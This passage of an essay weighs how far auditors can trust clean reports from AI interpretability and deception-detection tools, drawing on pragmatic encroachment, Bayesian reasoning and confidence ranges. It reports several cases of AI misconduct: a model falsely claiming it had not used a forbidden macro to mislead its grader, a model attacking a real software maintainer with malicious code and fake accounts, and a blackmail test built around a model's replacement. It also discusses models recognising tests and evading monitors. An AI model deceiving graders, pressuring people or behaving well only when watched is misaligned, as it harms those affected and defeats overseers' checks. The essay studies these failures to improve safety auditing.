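Sullivan thinks higher stakes also raise the standard for explanations of how a classifier works. Researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a result, and found that the second classifier relied heavily on superficial features such as makeup and hairstyle. The classifier therefore gave little support to a theory about face shape. But saliency maps can also mislead, and Sullivan argues that weaknesses in such methods that are tolerable at low stakes may be unacceptable at high ones.

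A purist could explain much of the contrast without mentioning stakes. The link between faces and sexual orientation was already scientifically controversial, so the second classifier needed more support even if an error could harm nobody. A cleaner test would compare two classifiers with equally good background evidence but very different consequences. Sullivan also sets deployment aside and writes about when a model can explain something or help people understand it, but the argument extends naturally to accepting a clean report. The auditors would need evidence from outside the text tool that models with hidden goals tend to produce text that reveals them, and they would need more of it to accept "no hidden goal" for a release than for a student's project.

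### Whose stakes count

So far, "the stakes" has mostly meant the executive's decision, but the people involved stand to lose very different things. The researcher who built the detector risks some embarrassment. The company risks money and its reputation, while members of the public could suffer most of the harm with no say in the decision.

Whose losses count can decide whether the model is released. The clean report leaves a 6.3% chance of a flaw. If a flawed release would be 10 times as bad for the company as holding back a sound model, the company can tolerate a chance of up to 9.1%, so it will release the model. If counting the harm to everyone else makes a flawed release 1,000 times as bad, the limit is about 0.1%, which rules out release.

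Defenders of pragmatic encroachment have no fully satisfying account of whose interests matter. The passenger who urgently needs to reach Foxboro both holds a belief about the train and will suffer if it is false. With an AI model, the believer and the person who would suffer can be different people. If only the believer's own interests counted, very weak evidence could justify an auditor with nothing to lose in believing that a model was sound.

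Biebel (2023), in *Pragmatic encroachment and justified group belief*, avoids that result by counting harm to others as part of the stakes. A tobacco company can't justify doubting that smoking is dangerous by pointing to its own profits, because millions of people will suffer or die if its doubts are misplaced.

Biebel's main claim is that if stakes affect justification, a group can be justified in believing something when its members are not, and vice versa. Suppose each member of a jury thinks it 65% likely that the defendant is guilty. That may be enough for each of them to believe it privately, since they will do little about it except perhaps avoid the defendant. But it isn't enough for the jury, which can send someone to prison. A purist would say that the jury needs to be surer before it acts, and might add that a verdict isn't a belief. Biebel replies that a jury's rules of evidence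 are part of how it makes up its mind, so its verdict shows what it is justified in believing.

Biebel also describes renting a flat through an agent who was convinced he could afford it, but her company still insisted on an official letter from his employer. The agent had little to lose by believing him, because the company wouldn't issue a lease without the letter. The company, however, faced the cost of an eviction if he couldn't pay.

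That arrangement works because somebody does demand the letter. In an AI company, each reviewer might lower their standard, expecting another to catch any mistake. The finding "no hidden goal" could then pass through several departments, and people could trust it more after each one, although nobody had checked it to the standard that the release requires.

Inductive risk raises the question of whose values should set the standard. MacGillivray asks what authority scientists have to decide which social consequences are acceptable. Hicks and colleagues agree that scientists shouldn't impose their personal values, but say scientists can use values that the public's representatives have endorsed, such as a regulator's legal duty to protect health. Dressel takes seriously the worry that scientists' values may restrict the choices of people who rely on their results but haven't agreed to those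 values. The reused cut-off restricted the developer's choices in this way, although the researcher never meant to influence a release.

### What an evaluator may write

Purists and defenders of pragmatic encroachment can agree about much of an evaluator's report. Whatever the stakes, the evaluator may write that the tool reported no flaw, how the auditors interpreted its output, and that on stated assumptions the chance of a flaw is 2.7%. The evaluator can add that, on those assumptions, releasing the model is better if a flawed release would be less than 36 times as bad as holding back a sound model. Readers could then supply their own values, as Jeffrey wanted.

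Purists and followers of Fantl and McGrath disagree about the sentence "We know that the model is sound." A follower of Fantl and McGrath would forbid it when a flawed release would be 1,000 times as bad as the other mistake, because the evaluator isn't then justified in believing it. A purist who thinks the evidence is good enough for knowledge would call the sentence true whatever the stakes. The purist might still advise leaving it out, because readers could take it as permission to release the model, but that would be a judgement about responsible conduct.

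A report also outlasts the situation it was written in. Biebel imagines two companies that hear the same sales pitch for a cable. The manufacturer's own tests show that it can withstand more than 5,000 pounds of force, but nobody has independently verified this. Flatbed would use the cable to secure crates of fertilizer on trucks, where little would go wrong if it were slightly weaker. Skywashers would use it to hold up window cleaners hundreds of feet above the street. Biebel thinks that Flatbed is justified in believing the figure and in publishing it on its website as a fact about its equipment, but that Skywashers isn't justified in believing it.

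But Skywashers might read Flatbed's website. If the writer's stakes determine what may be published, Flatbed has done nothing wrong, even though Skywashers can't tell from the plain statement that the evidence is too weak for its purposes. If the readers' stakes count, Flatbed may be justified in believing something that it shouldn't publish without qualification, and it would have to consider its likely readers. The purist's simpler advice is that Flatbed should say the figure comes from the manufacturer's own tests and let each reader decide whether that is good enough.

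If a planned internal trial becomes a worldwide release, an evaluator who accepts pragmatic encroachment may also have to withdraw "We know that the model is sound" from a report. The revised report should give the new plan as the reason for the change, so that readers don't think a new test result prompted it. A purist would keep the finding and change only the recommendation.

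## The view that unknown reliability calls for extra caution of its own

The evaluator's 2.7% combines the chance that the tool works but still misses a flaw with the chance that it cannot detect flaws at all. On a fourth view, this average omits something important, because the executive should be warier of a tool of unknown reliability than of one that is just as bad on average but has a known error rate.

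Orthodox Bayesians deny this, at least for a single report. They hold that a rational person gives each claim one exact probability, revises it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the best average result. Suppose engineers have tested a rival tool on thousands of known cases and found that it misses 24% of flaws, in no particular pattern, and gives 96% of sound models a clean report. The developer's untested tool has the same averages once we allow for the 20% chance that it is blind. One clean report from either tool therefore leaves a 2.7% chance of a flaw, and an executive deciding on that report alone should treat the two tools alike.

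### Ten clean reports in a row

The tools differ when the auditors run them more than once. Assume the runs are independent given the tool's state, meaning that once we know whether the tool works or is blind, an error on one run makes an error on the next no more likely.

With the tested tool, a clean report is four times as likely for a sound model as for a flawed one, so each clean report divides the odds of a flaw by four. The odds start at 1 to 9 and fall to 1 to about 9.4 million after ten clean reports, a very different result from the untested tool's.

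| Clean reports in a row | Chance of a flaw, tested tool | Chance of a flaw, untested tool | Chance that the untested tool is blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.4% | 24% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 million | 3.2% | 32% |
| 50 | negligible | 7.8% | 78% |
| 100 | negligible | 9.8% | 98% |

A working tool would almost certainly catch any flaw within a few runs, so after that, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the tool is blind and can't detect anything. But a working tool raises a false alarm on 5% of its runs on a sound model, and a blind one never does. A working tool would therefore be unlikely to complete 50 runs without a false alarm. As runs without an alarm accumulate, it becomes more likely that the tool is blind, and the chance of a flaw rises back towards the auditors' initial 10%.

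If releasing a flawed model is 20 times as bad as holding back a sound one, the executive should release the model after one clean report but not after 24 in a row, because the chance of a flaw has then risen above the 4.8% threshold for release. If a flawed release is more than 41 times as bad, no number of clean reports from this tool can justify release, whereas four from the tested tool would be enough even if a flawed release were 1,000 times as bad.

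An alarm would help because a blind tool never raises one. Nine clean reports and one alarm would therefore show that the untested tool works, and the chance of a flaw would be less than one in a hundred billion.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. In the experiments they cite, witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time, and Gunn and colleagues estimate that a witness would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that each witness to a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Under these assumptions, if guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses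 are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues think this gives a sound basis to an old rule of Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict.

These results use only standard probability theory, so a Bayesian need not accept any extra principle of caution to agree that unknown reliability matters a great deal when the auditors rely on repeated readings.

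### How the instrument fails

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a second positive report from the same instrument about the same thing always raises confidence. This does not contradict the table, because the instruments fail in different ways. Their unreliable instrument answers at random, so matching reports suggest that an instrument is reliable. A blind tool is perfectly consistent, so too much consistency suggests that a tool is blind.

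A second positive report from the same instrument can lower confidence in a hypothesis when it concerns a different prediction. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and each of its two predictions comes true 30% of the time if it is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. The instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and otherwise reports success 90% of the time regardless. A report that one prediction came true raises the hypothesis's probability to 51.3%, but a report that the other did too lowers it to 50.6%. Both predictions are unlikely to come true even if the hypothesis is right, so two reports of success make it more likely that the instrument is unreliable.

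Their model also shows when it is better to get the second report from a different instrument. Let *r* be the probability that an instrument is reliable, and *a* the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive report. If both instruments report on the same prediction, two independent instruments beat two reports from one whenever

$$2(1-r)(1-a) < 1.$$

When *r* and *a* are both low, using one instrument twice can do better, because an unreliable instrument would seldom give two positive reports, so the repetition is good evidence that it is reliable. But a blind tool always gives a clean report, so *a* equals 1 and the condition always holds. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau 2013) likewise finds that varied evidence regains its usual advantage if unreliable sources are systematically biased rather than random. If the developer had two untested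 tools, each with an independent 20% chance of being blind, one clean report from each would leave a 0.7% chance of a flaw, compared with 2.4% after two from the same tool.

Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, consider a source that is biased but still partly responsive to the truth, like a drug study whose sponsor wants a favourable result. They conclude that the value of matching reports depends on what one assumes about how the source produced them. The same is true of the table. If a blind tool raises an alarm at random on 5% of its runs, a long run of clean reports is no sign of blindness, and the chance of a flaw settles at about 2.2% instead of climbing back to 10%. The rise in the table therefore depends on how a blind tool is assumed to behave. On both assumptions, though, more clean reports can't lower the chance of a flaw below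 a certain level, and that level is far above what a very dangerous release would require.

### When the calculation may be wrong

The tested tool's figure of one in ten million is also somewhat suspect, because it depends on the runs being independent. If the tool misses a particular flaw once, it may well miss it every time.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is only the risk given that the argument behind it is sound. Let *c* be the calculated risk, *f* the chance that the argument is flawed, and *u* the risk if it is flawed. The overall risk is then

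$$(1-f)\,c+f\,u.$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the reader should think the risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's estimate.

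One in a thousand is not a harsh estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of a medical research database which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, which put the risk of destroying the Earth by creating "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, far more than the estimated risk.

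The collider had already run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument for its safety. The argument relied partly on the Earth's having survived natural collisions for so long, but if it hadn't survived, nobody would be here to observe that. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at under one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate estimate of the risk if the argument fails.

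Suppose that after ten clean reports from the tested tool, the executive thinks there is a 1% chance that the tool just repeats its first answer, so that ten reports are worth no more than one. In the formula, that possibility contributes 1% of 2.7%, which raises the chance of a flaw from one in 9.4 million to about one in 3,700. The previous calculation's figure of one in a hundred billion is even less believable than one in 9.4 million.

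Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it, but they point out that when an estimate is extremely low, nearly any other value is higher. The correction matters much less for ordinary figures. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that the executive's 2.7% estimate rested on a mistake and that the true figure was 10%, the corrected estimate would still round to 2.7%.

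Independent arguments reduce the problem, because one may hold even if another fails. The physicists who assessed whether CERN's Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes gave three arguments. They first argued that any black holes would quickly decay. Second, they argued that stable ones would probably keep their electric charge, in which case the effects of cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. Third, they argued that even if both of these arguments failed, the long lives of certain dense stars would rule out a rapid disaster. Ord and colleagues thought the three arguments together were much stronger than any one alone, but not strong enough to settle the matter when the whole Earth could be lost.

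### A wider range of probabilities for bigger decisions

The arguments so far don't require anyone to give up exact probabilities, but the decision theorist Brian Hill thinks people sometimes should. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2018), he describes two urns of black and white balls. You have seen a million draws from one, half of them black, but know nothing about the mix in the other. You may think there is a 50% chance of drawing black from either urn, but you will be much surer of that figure for the urn you have sampled. Many people would rather bet on that urn, and Hill thinks they are right, although an orthodox Bayesian must be indifferent between the two bets.

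In *Confidence and decision* (2013), Hill first proposed that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence a person needs in a probability judgement before using it. Instead of one exact probability, the person has a series of nested ranges. The narrowest contains the best guess, and the person is more confident in the wider ones because they exclude less. The stakes determine which range to use.

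Suppose the auditors' best guess is a 20% chance that the tool is blind. They are fairly confident that the right figure is between 10% and 30%, and very confident that it is between 5% and 60%. The executive still needs a way to choose when different probabilities in a range favor different actions. Under maximin, one option Hill discusses, the executive judges each action by its worst average result within the range. The table shows the results after one clean report, assuming that releasing a flawed model is 20 times as bad as holding back a sound one. Losses are in multiples of the loss from holding back a sound model.

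| Chance that the tool is blind | Chance of a flaw | Worst average loss from releasing | Worst average loss from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7% | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| 10% to 30% | 1.7% to 3.7% | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 5% to 60% | 1.1% to 6.6% | 1.31 | 0.99 |

The executive should release the model given either of the narrower ranges and hold it back given the widest, which spans the 4.8% threshold. Another rule is to prefer an action only if it does better at every probability in the range. Given the widest range, that rule favours neither action.

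Unlike the threshold formula, Hill's rule takes the absolute size of the stakes into account. In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill compare building a nuclear plant near a town with boarding a bus without a ticket. Both carry a small and uncertain chance of a bad outcome. If the good and bad outcomes of the plant were exactly 100,000 times as large as those of the bus ride, expected-utility theory would recommend the same choice in both cases, but they think it reasonable to be more cautious about the plant. Similarly, a developer could use the narrow range for a small trial and the widest for a worldwide release, even if the ratio between the two possible losses were the same.

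The auditors' ranges, and their confidence in each, depend only on the evidence, so this does not make Hill a defender of pragmatic encroachment. Hill's "cautiousness coefficient", which matches stakes to ranges, expresses a value judgement about how far to rely on shaky beliefs. The auditors could therefore supply the ranges and let someone else, such as a regulator, decide how much confidence a release requires. An auditor who had to report a single range would have to make part of that value judgement too, since a wider range leads to a more cautious decision.

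### Confidence in climate reports

Climate scientists already report something like Hill's ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, attaches levels of confidence to many of its probabilities. Its fifth assessment found with high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the world by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C eventually, and with medium confidence that the warming was very unlikely (a chance of at most 10%) to exceed 6°C.

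The ranges have since narrowed. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (2025), Hill cites the IPCC's 2021 findings that the value is likely between 2.5°C and 4°C (high confidence) and very likely below 5°C (medium confidence).

Ordinary decision theory does not use the IPCC's confidence levels. Bradley and colleagues show that Hill's rule does, and that it needs only their order, which is all the IPCC provides. In an example they built to fit the fifth assessment, the chance of more than 6°C of warming is at most 10% with medium confidence and at most 20% with high confidence. A planner could use the 10% if a mistake would do little harm and the 20% if it would be disastrous.

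The IPCC normally reports a finding at only one level of confidence. Bradley and colleagues recommend reporting it at several where the evidence allows, because choosing one can amount to deciding how cautious the reader should be. The developer's auditors could easily do this after one clean report. They might write that the chance of a flaw is below 4% with medium confidence and below 7% with high confidence.

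This would work well only if "high confidence" meant the same thing to everyone, and Bradley and colleagues accept that nobody has yet developed a proper scale for it. The problem would probably be worse for AI auditors, because an untested tool may have almost no evidence behind it, whereas IPCC authors can at least judge how much evidence they have and how well different lines of it agree.

The ends of a range can also be as hard to defend as a single number. If the auditors' widest range stopped at 40% instead of 60%, the chance of a flaw would be at most 4.7%, and maximin would permit release. Someone who doubts that anyone can justify an exact 20% should have similar doubts about an exact 60%. A Bayesian could fairly say that Hill's rule has only moved the guesswork to the ends of the range. Hill's defenders can answer that a range makes the guesswork visible, but the executive's decision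 still depends on it.

### When free evidence is unwelcome

Bayesians have a more serious objection. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) examines how this result can fail for people who use ranges of probabilities.

Suppose the executive knows that the chance of a flaw is exactly 4%, and so plans to release the model. Someone then offers free use of a perfect detector that prints either A or B. One letter means "flawed" and the other means "sound", but the manual is missing, and the executive has no idea how likely A is to mean "flawed". Whichever letter the detector prints, the chance of a flaw could then be anything from 0% to 100%, so an executive who follows maximin would hold the model back. Before looking, however, the executive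 prefers to release it, and so it would make sense to pay not to look.

This is an example of dilation, in which new information widens a range of probabilities. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, accept that people who use sets of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring relevant information. That seems hard to accept for a safety audit, because it could give a company a rational excuse for refusing to look at its own test results.

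Bradley and Steele prefer decision theories that permit people to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to avoid it. Under the more permissive rule from the previous example, neither action is better at every probability after the detector prints a letter. The executive may therefore look at the letter and still go ahead with the release, so there is no need to pay to avoid seeing it. However, the more permissive rule gives less guidance.

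Good's proof assumes that people are certain they will update on the evidence in the standard way. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that even orthodox Bayesians who doubt this can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant evidence. For example, an executive might reasonably expect to misread an ambiguous result under deadline pressure. But the executive has a reason to guard against misreading the evidence, whereas in the detector case maximin recommends ignorance even to someone who makes no mistakes.

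Hill also answers the older charge that anyone without exact probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose you know that an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black balls and at least 20 white ones. You might pay up to $100,000 for a ticket that pays $1 million if the next ball drawn is black, and refuse to sell that ticket for less than $800,000. Nobody can exploit you by trading at those prices. But you may miss some good trades, and in the developer's case that could mean holding back a sound model.

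### Caution and doing nothing

Rules like maximin seem to favour inaction because the better-understood option does well when only the worst case counts, and that option is usually to carry on as before. On the widest range, releasing the model has an average loss between 0.2 and 1.3, while holding it back always has a loss between 0.93 and 0.99.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that "doing nothing" is itself an option, and that people who have to choose must work with whatever rough probabilities they have. The paper compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of a disaster without large statistical trials to rely on. So rough probabilities can also be a reason to stop something. The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote, similarly advises people to do their best with uncertain probabilities and stay with expected value.

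Hill's partial answer is that the widest ranges are only for the biggest decisions. Maximin with one fixed range would be as cautious about a dollar as about a billion dollars, but under Hill's rule someone with a dollar at stake can go by the best guess. The rule also doesn't always favour holding back. Suppose that keeping the old model in service carried a risk, anywhere from 0 to 10%, of a security disaster as bad as releasing a flawed model. The worst average loss from holding back would then be about 3, compared with 1.3 from releasing, so maximin would recommend release. The rule rejects whichever option has the worse worst case, so an executive who applies it only to the new model is misusing it.

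Ord and colleagues address the worry that taking small, poorly understood risks seriously would forbid almost everything. Nobody can completely rule out a disaster from dropping a pencil, they reply, but not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. The risks of releasing a model that may have a dangerous flaw and of holding it back don't cancel out in this way. The developer's risk also isn't tiny, since even the bottom of the widest range is about 1%.

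A Bayesian and a follower of Hill who faced the widest range would both want to delay the release until they knew whether the tool can detect flaws, if they could find out easily enough. They would disagree if the decision couldn't wait. If releasing a flawed model were 20 times as bad as wrongly holding the model back, the Bayesian would use the 20% figure and release it. A follower of Hill who used maximin and thought the decision important enough for the widest range would hold it back.

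## What is known about the instruments used on AI models

Whether a delay would help the executive depends on what people could learn about the tool in the meantime. Physicists could rely on thermometers they had not validated because errors did little harm, later work would correct them, independent checks existed, and mercury behaves the same whether or not it is observed. All four conditions are in some doubt for the instruments that companies use on AI models before a release.

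Companies test a model's behaviour by putting it in invented situations and recording what it does. They also search transcripts of its earlier work and use tools that read its activations. The text tool in the developer's example, a natural language autoencoder, is one of these tools. Its makers have published a long account of its faults, so it is a good one to examine closely.

### How the text tool works

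Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build the tool from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it in fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. If *h* is the activation and *R*(*z*) is what the reconstructor makes of the description *z*, training pushes down the average of

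$$\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2,$$

the squared distance between the two. The reconstructor learns from the correct activation, and the verbalizer earns a higher reward for descriptions that the reconstructor can use.

The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

$$1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

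Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing $\bar h$ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text loses 20% to 40% of the variation, and nobody knows what the lost part contains. About 95% of the training text resembled the general text that models first learn from. A tool could therefore score well while leaving out anything that rarely matters in such text, which might include a hidden goal.

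The score is not a very good guide to usefulness either. The version for Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower throughout training than the versions for two Claude Haiku models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information that the activations ought to hold. (The models differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.)

The formula does not reward a description for being true, or even for being in English. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the score kept rising. The team now starts by training both copies on summaries in which another model, Claude Opus 4.5, guessed what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far. This keeps the text readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept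 that starting from another model's guesses introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

Researchers looked for a private code in the finished tools by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse. It should have done much worse if it relied on a code that depended on the exact wording, so it seems to use roughly what a human reader would. But the two copies can agree on a description and both be wrong, just as Regnault's matching thermometers could share an error.

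### True themes and false details

Some of the tool's mistakes are easy to catch, because auditors can compare a description with the text the model was reading. When the model read about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The tool makes false claims like this at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce it. Broad themes are right more often than names or quotations, and a claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

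The team therefore reads descriptions for themes and repetition, which seems sensible. However, the evidence for these rules comes from claims about the text in front of the model. An auditor who applies them to claims about what the model wants or plans has no such text to check against and is extrapolating, much as Cavendish did when he assumed mercury kept contracting regularly as it cooled.

There is better evidence that the descriptions have some connection with what the model does. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. When they scaled up the difference enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.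 However, this steering worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were very odd. Replacing the activation with the reconstructed one had no effect on Opus 4.6.

A second experiment is more impressive because the edit did not contain the answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. When the team edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The underlying behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

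These experiments are evidence that a description can capture something the model uses. But to trust a clean report, an auditor needs evidence that if the model has a hidden goal, some description will mention it.

### What the tool has found

The developers' best argument for the tool is that it has helped them find real problems. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model wrote any of it, and hardly ever to any other foreign language. This led the team to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

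In another case, testers rigged a calculating tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on that. A separate method, which traces how parts of the network influence an output, supported this account.

In a more worrying case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in a script despite instructions not to, then added a line stating that it had not. According to the descriptions, it was thinking about how to mislead whoever graded the work, although it wrote nothing about this. The motive is hard to confirm, but anyone can see the macro and the false statement in the script.

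In all of these cases the auditors got a lead from the tool and had other evidence to compare it with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the tool this way, to suggest hypotheses that slower methods can test. A tool can be very good at suggesting hypotheses but nearly useless for showing that there is nothing to find.

Suppose a tool exposes 15% of hidden goals, about its best rate on the model in which Anthropic planted one, and raises a false alarm on 1% of models without them. If there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, an alarm raises that chance to about 63%, while a clean report lowers it only to 8.7%.

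People also treat false alarms and missed problems differently. Auditors investigate an alarm, so if it is false, they lose some time but find out. Nobody investigates a clean report in the same way, because it gives them nowhere to look. The low standard that is good enough for finding leads is therefore far too low for a tool cited to show that a model is safe.

The discoveries show that the tool can detect some problems. But finding a model's confusion about a user's native language is weak evidence that the tool would find a goal the model has reason to conceal. A model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as an implanted trigger for bad behaviour, even when other methods can detect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not know whether their tool would find dangerous information of this kind.

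### Measuring a suspicion nobody can observe

The team had no ground truth for whether a model silently suspected it was being tested, so they checked whether the tool's readings moved in the right direction when that suspicion should rise or fall.

For each response, the researchers took descriptions at 50 randomly chosen tokens. Another AI model judged whether each description expressed suspicion, and the response counted as suspicious if any of them did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model on 97% of them, which validates the grading but doesn't show whether the descriptions were accurate.

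They then made three comparisons using Opus 4.6:

- Tests and real use: among 50 coding sessions from inside Anthropic, the tool flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion.
- Steering: on six evaluations, the team pushed the model's activations towards or away from the pattern associated with being tested. The readings rose and fell as expected on all six.
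- Realism: the team had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

This resembles Hacking's example of biologists injecting fluid into a cell and watching the image change. It is good evidence that the readings respond to something closely related to suspicion. But a thermometer that always moves in the right direction can still read ten degrees too low, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not claim that the size of a reading is meaningful. They advise using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions.

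In one evaluation, the tool clearly underestimated how often the model suspected it was being tested. The evaluation checks whether the model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. The tool detected suspicion less often than the model stated it outright. The model's own statements are about as close to ground truth as anyone can get, and the tool missed cases that a person could have found by reading the transcript.

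Sampling explains part of this. If a response has 5,000 tokens and only 40 of them express suspicion, 50 random picks will miss all 40 about two times in three. Reading every token would be slow because the tool writes up to 500 tokens about each one, and the team considers this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. More thorough sampling might not help much, since the descriptions did not mention the suspicion even right beside the words where the model expressed it.

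An auditor could ask the model whether it thought it was in a test. This is easier, but the question may prompt the model to notice clues it had missed, and a deceptive model could lie. The team speculates that the text tool's reports might be accurate even when the model is dishonest, because the tool's training rewards it for describing the activation fully. That would be a great advantage if true, but confirming it would require models known to be dishonest.

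### Why nobody can yet grade a deception detector

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the examples they would need to measure how well any deception detector works, and that such examples are hard to get. The paper is concerned with strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To measure what share of these cases a detector catches, researchers must first be confident which cases are strategic deception.

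One difficulty is that deceptive behaviour need not involve a strategy. A stick insect fools predators without doing anything, and a dog that only wants to play may whine at the door because whining has worked before. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the other player will think. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. The model might have been planning to deceive the monitor, or it might only have acquired a habit of harsher wording, and a detector of strategic deception should raise an alarm only in the first case.

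Role-play can also make the results of deception tests ambiguous. Language models usually behave as honest assistants, so researchers often induce deception by putting them in a story that encourages it. A model that then says something false may be trying to deceive someone, or may just be playing the part it was given. Smith and colleagues find this ambiguity in MASK, a set of honesty tests that the AI company xAI uses to manage risk.

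A prompt meant to make a model lie may change what the model believes. If the model now believes the false statement, it is being honest when it repeats that statement. A researcher who labels the answer a lie will then count it as an error when a good lie detector doesn't flag it.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. They think each could help but expect most of the same difficulties to return:

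- Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false and ignore its intentions. They would still need to know what it believes.
- They could take the labels from the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues think this is sound for the models of 2025 but may not remain so. It also depends on the model writing its reasons down, which Mythos Preview did not do when it misreported the macro.
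- They could train models to deceive. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is deceptive in a sense, but it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.
- They could collect deception that occurs in ordinary use. Nobody has set up these cases, so there is less worry about role-play, but somebody must reconstruct the motive afterwards.
- They could test a detector on simple deception and hope that it also works on the strategic kind. Machine-learning systems often do carry over to harder cases, but showing that this one had would require the missing examples.

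Real incidents have since supplied more candidates. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the Institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real and unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. This makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as role-play. Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment, in which researchers change what a model has reason to believe and see whether it acts differently. However, these few cases took weeks to interpret, and they are still far from enough to measure a catch rate.

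The argument counts mainly against citing the fact that a deception detector flagged nothing as evidence that a model is honest. It does not show that such detectors are useless. Smith and colleagues say that a detector with any signal could help reduce the risk, for instance by flagging suspicious reasoning for people to examine.

### Models that recognise tests

In at least some evaluations, AI models now often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Earlier that year, Opus 4.6 had voiced suspicion in more than 5% of responses on only one of the 16 evaluations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined. The tests differ, so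 the two figures do not measure a trend.

A flawed model that suspects it is being tested might behave well only during the test, so its clean result could be wrong. Suspicion alone doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because a sound model will behave well whether or not it suspects a test, and its clean result will be correct.

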